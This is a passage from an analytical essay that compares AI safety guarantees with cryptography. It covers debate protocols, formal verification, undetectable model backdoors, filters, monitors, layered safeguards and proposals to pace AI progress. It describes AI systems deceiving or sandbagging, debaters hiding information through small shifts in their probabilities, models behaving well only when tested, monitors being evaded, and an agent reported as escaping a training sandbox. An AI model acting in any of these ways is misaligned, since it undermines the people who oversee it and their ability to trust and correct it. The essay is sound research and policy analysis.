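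The theorem allows the liar unlimited computing power, but it requires the honest debater to have it too. Bob needs the correct number of primes in each range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues knew takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^100 for n = 200. They described the complexity results as analogies and said that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which people would have to test. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, a judge who saw six pixels was right 59.4% of the time. When two simulated debaters chose the pixels, the correct answer won 88.9% of the time.

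### Mistakes that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a mistake that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

In their simplest example, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit challenge number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast primality test and knows that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that there is no such factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably tell for every X could factor the number.

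The honest debater can reply only that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two situations apart. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking one step at random will miss the error 99.9% of the time.

In this example the difficulty of factoring protects the liar, and an honest debater with a large quantum computer could expose the lie. Barnes and Christiano doubted that factoring itself would cause much trouble, because a judge could learn to recognize such arguments. They worried more that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the conclusions people can trust are roughly those the debater could have verified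 in full.

### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In one version, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her work. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob can find a mistake by following the work from the beginning, so Alice can't hide one by being cleverer.

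People's judgements vary, so another version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate, and otherwise Bob wins.

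The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it can still be large. The published protocol uses 192d² log 100 samples to settle a disputed step, where d = 150K and K measures how much small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 million ratings for one step. The constants suit the proof, and a practical version would use far smaller ones, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

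The protocol also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. A model may have learned to answer a question correctly without having such an argument, much as an experienced doctor may recognize a disease without being able to justify every step of the diagnosis. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Betting against the estimator

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the original debate, which was that the debaters went straight to the point of disagreement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to recover this advantage in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one.

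Suppose Alice claims a large number is prime. A fast test shows that it's the product of two primes, but neither debater can factor it. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and as far as anyone can tell, it could equally well be any of the ten.

In the original debate, Bob would have to guess the range, and Alice could then divide that range again. Here, Bob says that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. Alice must choose a claim and bet that Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she chooses at random and bets that it's too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She gains nothing from the obfuscation because she can't find the flaw either.

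The general theorem is that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining much on average by lying. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by starting with uninformed probabilities and correcting errors that Alice could exploit until none are left. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows only that a good enough strategy exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds it.

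Bob, the estimator, needs more computing power than Alice, the prover, so the guarantee again depends on a limited attacker. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. For ten claims, that factor alone is about 10 billion, although a good estimator may need much less in practice. In cryptographic terms, the protocol is closer to an argument than to a proof, because a prover with far more computing power than Bob might find and exploit errors in his probabilities.

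But this limit should last longer than most, because it depends on how capable Alice is relative to Bob, and the developer controls both. If Alice becomes more capable, the developer can make Bob more capable too. An inability argument, by contrast, fails once a model passes a fixed level of capability. The comparison between Alice and Bob is reliable only if the developer knows what Alice can do, and Alice could hide that by sandbagging.

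True claims must also be *stable*. A claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 10 of those 40 at random would leave no majority. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, because a single wrong step, chosen at random, invalidates it.

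If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol may reject it. Safety doesn't depend on stability, because an honest Bob can beat a false claim without it. For a safety method, rejecting a true claim is better than accepting a false one, but the stability requirement excludes much careful reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

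The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a system could satisfy it while answering 99.9% of questions correctly and giving a false answer to the most important one. In cryptography, a definition that allowed rare but deliberate failures would be too weak, because an attacker chooses which cases to attack.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026. The proofs for OAEP and SPHINCS+ had needed similar repairs.

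### One prover instead of two

Debate works only if at least one side has a reason to expose the other's lies. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt this condition will hold and use a method without a second debater. They also object that debate requires equally capable systems. This objection applies more to the 2018 theorem than to the 2023 one, in which an honest debater can win even if it is weaker.

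One proposal is to ask only for conclusions that survive some mistakes. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million human judgements but would stay the same if up to 1% of them were different. If more than 1% are wrong, a judge who checks 500 at random has at least a 99.3% chance of finding an error. The difficulty is preventing the system from changing its answers after it learns which ones the judge will check.

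Two of the protocols are proofs and two are arguments. The best argument for conclusions of this kind takes a fixed number of rounds, while the proofs take more rounds as the depth of the calculation grows. But the argument relies on a hash tree, so a system that could find hash collisions could cheat. Nothing in the 2026 attacks suggests that common hash functions are about to fail, but an AI system clever enough to need this kind of supervision is also more likely to find a new attack on them, so the slower proofs are the safer choice.

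| Protocol | Dishonest side | Honest side | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | unlimited | unlimited | perfect play |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | unlimited | polynomial time | people could check all the work |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | prover limited | estimator needs more computation than the prover | stability, for true claims to win |
| Chen and colleagues, proofs | unlimited | polynomial time | the conclusion survives some errors |
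| Chen and colleagues, arguments | polynomial time | polynomial time | the same, or a database with a special algebraic form |

A debate can also do harm when it reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for other reasons. In the 2023 protocol, the judge accepts small errors in a debater's probabilities, so a debater could shift each one slightly to convey information unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A check for persistent shifts makes this harder but doesn't fully prevent it. The debate theorems are correct, but they count only a wrong verdict as a break, much as early definitions of encryption counted only the recovery of the whole message.

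### Proofs about the world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs that would hold even against a superintelligence. A proof can be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it, and no amount of intelligence can produce a valid proof of a false statement. They therefore propose requiring an AI system, even one whose workings nobody understands, to prove that an action is safe before taking it. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence.

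In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automated method extracted its algorithm as an ordinary program. The researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark also argues that it should be illegal to sell AGI without at least a numerical bound on its risk, as it is for medicines.

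*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a broader version with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Developers of sufficiently dangerous systems would have to provide the evidence.

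Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world accurately enough. Engineers verified software for the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

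Proving that a new virus is harmless is harder still, because it would require a model of the human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

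A commenter on Dickson's post replies that he makes the proposals sound more ambitious than they are. Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Supporters also argue that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. They add that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary life. Critics answer that knowing these laws is very different from being able to predict what a virus will do.

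The narrower guarantees are worth having, but Dickson is right that their weakness is the world model. The proof holds however intelligent the AI system is, but only if the world model includes everything the system could exploit. In 2014, for example, researchers showed that a program could change data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading the cells next to it. Proofs about software normally assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Relying on such a proof therefore means assuming that the AI system won't discover an effect the modellers missed, which becomes less plausible as the system gets more capable.

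*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Shor's algorithm undermined some cryptographic guarantees without any revision of physics, because cryptographers had left quantum mechanics out of their model of a computer. Plans to contain an AI system with encryption also depend on a limited attacker, because they assume that the system can't break the encryption.

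### Proofs that a defence cannot work

Hardness assumptions can also protect an attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays someone else to train a model. A dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model give the wrong answer. The paper proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will detect. For some training methods, even an auditor who can read the model's weights and training data won't find it.

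Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine filters, the separate programs that screen a model's prompts and responses. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters can't reliably stop harmful content without access to the model's internals. Companies usually want a filter to be much cheaper to run than the model, but the model may then be able to interpret text that the weaker filter can't. Ball and colleagues conclude that a safe model needs good judgement of its own.

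The failure of a hardness assumption may help defenders. If a trainer planted a backdoor using a signature scheme and somebody later broke the scheme, an auditor with a copy of the model might be able to find the backdoor. Better attacks could therefore make old models easier to inspect, even though they make recorded messages more dangerous to their senders.

The impossibility theorem would probably still apply, though, because it needs only one secure signature scheme to exist, while a bank depends on the particular scheme in its software. Shor's algorithm broke RSA signatures, but an attacker could use hash-based signatures instead. The results about auditors who can read the weights are more likely to be undermined by new mathematics, because they rest on more specialized assumptions, one of which is related to lattices. If all of this cryptography failed, the theorems would no longer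 rule out good detectors and filters, but somebody would still have to invent them.

These results also show only that some backdoors can be undetectable, not that every real backdoor is. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes in its title between those constructions and backdoors that an attacker plants by tampering with training data. It cites 2025 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them.

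A backdoor is easiest to remove when the correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, but a backdoor makes it give the wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the model about 27 and 20. It answers 81 and 60, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. Each question on its own is a random number, so it's very unlikely to set off the backdoor, however much computing power the attacker had. The user gets the right answer without learning whether the model had a backdoor.

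## How far does the precedent carry over to AI safety?

People were comparing AI safety with cryptography long before the first post-quantum standards were published. *AI safety mindset*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, begins with how security engineers prepare for intelligent adversaries who will look for any flaw. An AI system smarter than its designers might likewise find unforeseen ways to pursue a goal, so designing one safely should be hard in much the same way.

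Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, developed the idea in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In one example, a programmer with "ordinary paranoia" worries that a thief will read a file of users' passwords and guards it more carefully. A cryptographer stores only a hash of each password, so the file is of little use to a thief. The cryptographer then has to assume only that the hash is hard to reverse, not that nobody will ever reach the file. Yudkowsky wants safety arguments for AI to rest on as few assumptions as possible too. In *Security Mindset*, elspood warns, from more than twenty years of attacking and defending computers, that a system won't have a security feature unless somebody designs it in.

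These writers mostly borrow cryptographers' ways of thinking. The post-quantum migration also shows what people did after a whole family of guarantees failed, but AI developers' situation differs in several ways.

### Thirty years of notice

Shor presented his algorithm in 1994, and NIST published the first replacements for the cryptography it threatens in 2024. As far as anyone knows, no quantum computer read a secret message in those thirty years. By contrast, AI models beat AISI's hardest test network eight months after a model first completed a far easier one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

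The best reply is that cryptographers wasted most of their warning. NIST didn't ask for proposals until 22 years after Shor's announcement, and US agencies were still making inventories in 2026. AI developers have had general warnings for decades too, so perhaps how much warning people get matters less than whether they have agreed what to do with it.

This argument has some merit, but Shor's warning was also unusually precise. It identified the systems that would fail and the kind of machine that would break them, so other researchers could estimate how many qubits the attack needed. Nobody has a comparable result for AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

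### What would count as a break

Cryptographers agree on what it means to break an encryption scheme, but there is no such definition for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Shafi Goldwasser was at first interested in using cryptographic tools for alignment, but it is usually described in terms of "human values", and she told an interviewer "I don't even know what that means" (quoted in *Slipping past security targets* (2025)). Without such a definition, nobody can state a reduction. A red team that gets a model to behave oddly can't prove that it has broken anything, and the developer can always reply that the behaviour doesn't count.

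Cryptography had no good definition either until Goldwasser and Micali supplied one in the 1980s. AI researchers could begin with narrower properties. Suppose a developer uses a monitoring program to catch an AI system that hides flaws in the software it writes. A game for that property might go like this:

1. A red team has an AI system write two versions of a program, one honest and one with a hidden flaw.
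2. A referee flips a coin and shows the monitor one version.
3. The monitor guesses which version it saw.

Blind guessing wins half the time, as in the encryption game, so outsiders could compare monitors by how far they beat 50%. But a monitor with a good score can still be useless when flaws are rare. Suppose a monitor is right 95% of the time on both clean and flawed programs, and one program in 10,000 has a planted flaw. Among 10,000 programs, it would probably catch the flawed one but also raise about 500 false alarms. A person would have to check every alarm, so the definition also has to limit false alarms.

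A larger problem is that the developer has tested the monitor against only one saboteur and has no reduction that extends the result to a whole class of saboteurs. Narrow games are still useful because they make some claims testable, but passing many of them wouldn't show that a system is aligned.

### Failures before and after deployment

NIST could drop Rainbow and SIKE because they failed while they were still candidates. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that AI developers won't have this option with a dangerously capable system. In his view, they must align it on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue, adds that people who build a very new kind of system have to invent their own best practices.

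Testing AI agents is also less safe than testing cryptography, because an agent can act and cause harm during a test, whereas SIKE couldn't harm anyone while cryptographers attacked it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

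One can answer Yudkowsky by pointing to the same incident, in which the agent escaped, nobody died, and OpenAI stopped and looked for the cause. On this view, every weaker model gives developers practice, so they will have had many tries before the critical one. Cryptographers also practice, by factoring small numbers to predict how hard large ones are to factor.

The strength of this reply depends on whether small failures resemble large ones. In factoring they do, and a formula relates the two. But testers can't practice catching a deceptive AI system on a model too weak to deceive them. The 2026 incidents are mildly encouraging because systems failed visibly before they were capable of much worse, but developers can't count on the next kind of failure being visible.

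### An attacker inside the system

An AI system may be both the product and the attacker, which is never true of a cipher. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this framing is mistaken. He argues in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that a model trained to predict doesn't look for ways to make its predictions easier, because predicting is something it does, not something it wants. The laws that govern training also don't adapt to a developer's defences. In his view, an adversary exists only if training has already gone wrong, so researchers should focus on training.

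Pope is right that training doesn't plot against anyone. But training that rewards a high score will strengthen any behaviour that raises the score, including tricks the developer never thought of, so somebody still has to look for gaps. A guarantee is also most useful when training has gone wrong, so the adversary class should include that case even if Pope's argument is a good reason to think it unlikely.

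The defender has one advantage that cryptographers lack. Watrous had to work hard to rewind a quantum attacker, but a developer can rewind an AI model by restoring a saved copy of its state, and the model won't remember the first conversation. A tester could, for example, offer it the same chance to cheat a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to learn what makes it cheat. This stops working if the model can tell a test from real use, because it can then behave well in every replay.

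### Who can check

Outsiders could run Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE themselves, and two outsiders needed only eight days to find the mistake in Chen's lattice algorithm.

Outsiders who check claims about AI systems depend on the developer for evidence and for permission to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to redact non-public information. To avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Even full publication might not have settled the question, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible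 interpretations.

Cryptography has become less open too. Only a small group can check the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government. Google partly got around this kind of secrecy by proving in zero knowledge that it had a circuit for attacking elliptic curves. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a hash of a model's weights and later proving that the model with that hash got a certain score on a test. The proof would take an enormous amount of computation for the largest models, and it would establish only the score, whose meaning people usually dispute.

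Evaluators who work inside the company would probably help more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic, proposes making them mandatory by law, among other requirements. METR's experience suggests that such a law should also specify what evaluators may publish.

### Assumptions with dates on them

Several of cryptography's practices could still help AI developers. The easiest is to write down the assumptions behind a safety argument. If a company relies on reading the reasoning that its model writes out before acting, its argument depends on the assumptions that this text reflects what the model is really doing, that the reader understands it, that copies of the model can't pass messages some other way, and that the model can't edit the record. The company would note beside each assumption who had tried to break it, for how long, and when.

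A list of assumptions can't include those nobody has noticed. Cryptographers, for example, once assumed classical physics without realizing it. But a list would at least show which of the known assumptions nobody had ever attacked.

Each assumption could also have an expiry date. NIST will deprecate RSA after 2030 whether or not anybody has built a quantum computer that can break it, so the deadline doesn't depend on agreement about when such a machine will arrive. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases* for AI, borrowing from practice with self-driving cars. The developer attaches a measurable indicator to each claim in the safety case. When an indicator crosses its limit, software flags every claim that depends on it, and people have to revise those claims or withdraw the system. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on the template for cyber inability arguments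 described earlier.

Suppose a hospital relies on the argument that the only models able to break into a network like its own are closed ones with their safeguards on. AISI estimates that published models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so the hospital should stop relying on that argument four months after a closed model first breaks into such a network, or sooner if a published model does so before then.

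An expiry date can turn out wrong in at least two ways. The rate of progress may change. If a developer had set a date in early 2024 by extrapolating from the previous two years of Epoch's index, the index would have risen by the expected amount in just over half the time allowed. The people in charge may also move the date, as NIST did with SHA-1. An expiry date for an AI system is more credible if someone other than the developer can enforce it.

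An indicator is no help against a failure as sudden as SIKE's.

### Layers that fail together

An AI developer can imitate a hybrid scheme by combining a model's refusals with a filter on its answers and a monitor for suspicious patterns of use. If each layer misses one attack in a hundred and the misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three.

The three layers are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one attack in a thousand uses a trick that fools all of them, perhaps because the developer built them from similar models trained on similar text. Then about one attack in a thousand gets through, and the extra layers add much less protection than they seemed to. Using a monitor from the same family as the model it watches is like backing up ML-KEM with FrodoKEM, since both schemes rely on lattice problems. A developer could get more independence by making one layer something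 other than a language model, such as blocking the agent's network access.

Feedback can also make the layers much less effective. If the system reveals which layer blocked a request, an attacker may be able to find wording that passes the first layer, keep it, and then work on the second. That takes about 100 tries per layer, or 300 in all, instead of a million. Error messages created the same weakness in encryption schemes, and part of the fix was to make every failure look the same. AI developers can do that too, although it will annoy honest users who want to know why the system refused.

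### Margin, paid attackers and a fallback

An AI developer can't lengthen a key, but it could leave a margin by adopting the safeguards for the next capability level before a model reaches that level. OpenAI's models went from well below its High threshold in cybersecurity to Critical in thirteen months, so a margin of one level would have lasted for only part of that time. The margin would still have been useful, because OpenAI could have tested the stronger safeguards before depending on them.

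Prizes have drawn attackers to cryptography for decades. AI developers can likewise pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, and should publish how much effort went into the failed attempts. The payment has to compete with what a criminal would pay for the same method. A developer can also undermine the test by choosing who takes part and forbidding them to publish. Human attackers are also a poor substitute for a misaligned model. A developer could train a copy of its model to be hostile and set it against the safeguards, but that copy might misbehave differently from a model that became misaligned by accident.

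The last practice is to have a replacement ready, which in cryptography means a second algorithm and the ability to switch to it quickly. An AI developer would keep an older, better understood model in working order and practise moving customers back to it. Customers will object because the older model does the job worse, whereas ML-KEM does the same job as the elliptic curve it replaces. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The fallback also fails if the older model has the same flaw, which is likely when the flaw comes from a training method used for both models.

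### A waiting period

Cryptographers have to assume a limit on the attacker's computer because they can't impose one. An AI developer decides how it trains its own models, so it can choose to limit them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks had time to catch up.

His November essay proposes a legal "speed limit" that would make a developer with a much stronger new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

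The length of the wait matters more as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If each model could help build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. Somebody also has to decide what "much stronger" means.

Ninety days is probably also too short to learn whether a new model is safe. AISI needed five months just to build the Zero Energy network. If testers discovered in the first week that every existing test was too easy for a model, they couldn't finish a new test of that kind before the 90 days ended.

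Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the slowdown Amodei proposes is a step in the right direction but far too short. Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US doesn't have that long a lead over China, so a slowdown of that length would probably need an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, a question that evidence from cryptography can't settle.

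### Limiting perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes a limit on capability instead of speed. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which its chief scientist had defended eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

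Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it tasks. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. Testers give the pretrained model a passage it hasn't seen, and at each step they note the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the logarithms and reverse the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, or *loss*. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

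On OpenAI's perplexity-based measure, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't predict exactly which. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Choosing a limit on this measure is therefore like choosing a key length without a formula for how much computation an attack needs.

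Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. These figures from Kaplan's reply, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare loss with a general capability index:

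| Model | Loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit near GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed the company in that time.

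Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change a model's measured loss by changing its mix of training data or the format of the test. In an extreme case, a developer could multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to a symbol that never occurs in real text. Every logarithm would change by the same amount, so the loss would rise by 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would score about 0.80 and look weaker than the one that made breakthroughs in mathematics. The developer could recover the full model just by ignoring the extra symbol. An inspector with access to the model would catch this trick, but would have more trouble proving that a company had chosen its training data to score badly.

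The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3. Progress would therefore continue at 52% of its current rate, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%, so the limit would at most halve it. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and companies under a limit would presumably try harder to improve in other ways. He adds that halving the rate might be quite useful.

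Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws around the world were written on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has since revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A rule that applied only to training runs above that size would not have covered most of those models.

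Kaplan prefers to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure. METR's redacted assessment was about the speedup of AI research, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide how good it is.

Perplexity would probably work better as a trigger than as a limit. If a fall in loss only required a company to run new tests and review its safety case, the company would have less to gain by disguising its loss, and regulators wouldn't need to know in advance which abilities appear at a loss of 0.70. The trigger would still miss a model that improved through reinforcement learning alone, so a large jump in general capability should also require the same tests and review.

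OpenAI hasn't proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), commenting on OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since companies could still agree on those details. However, a limit can bind only the companies that accept it.
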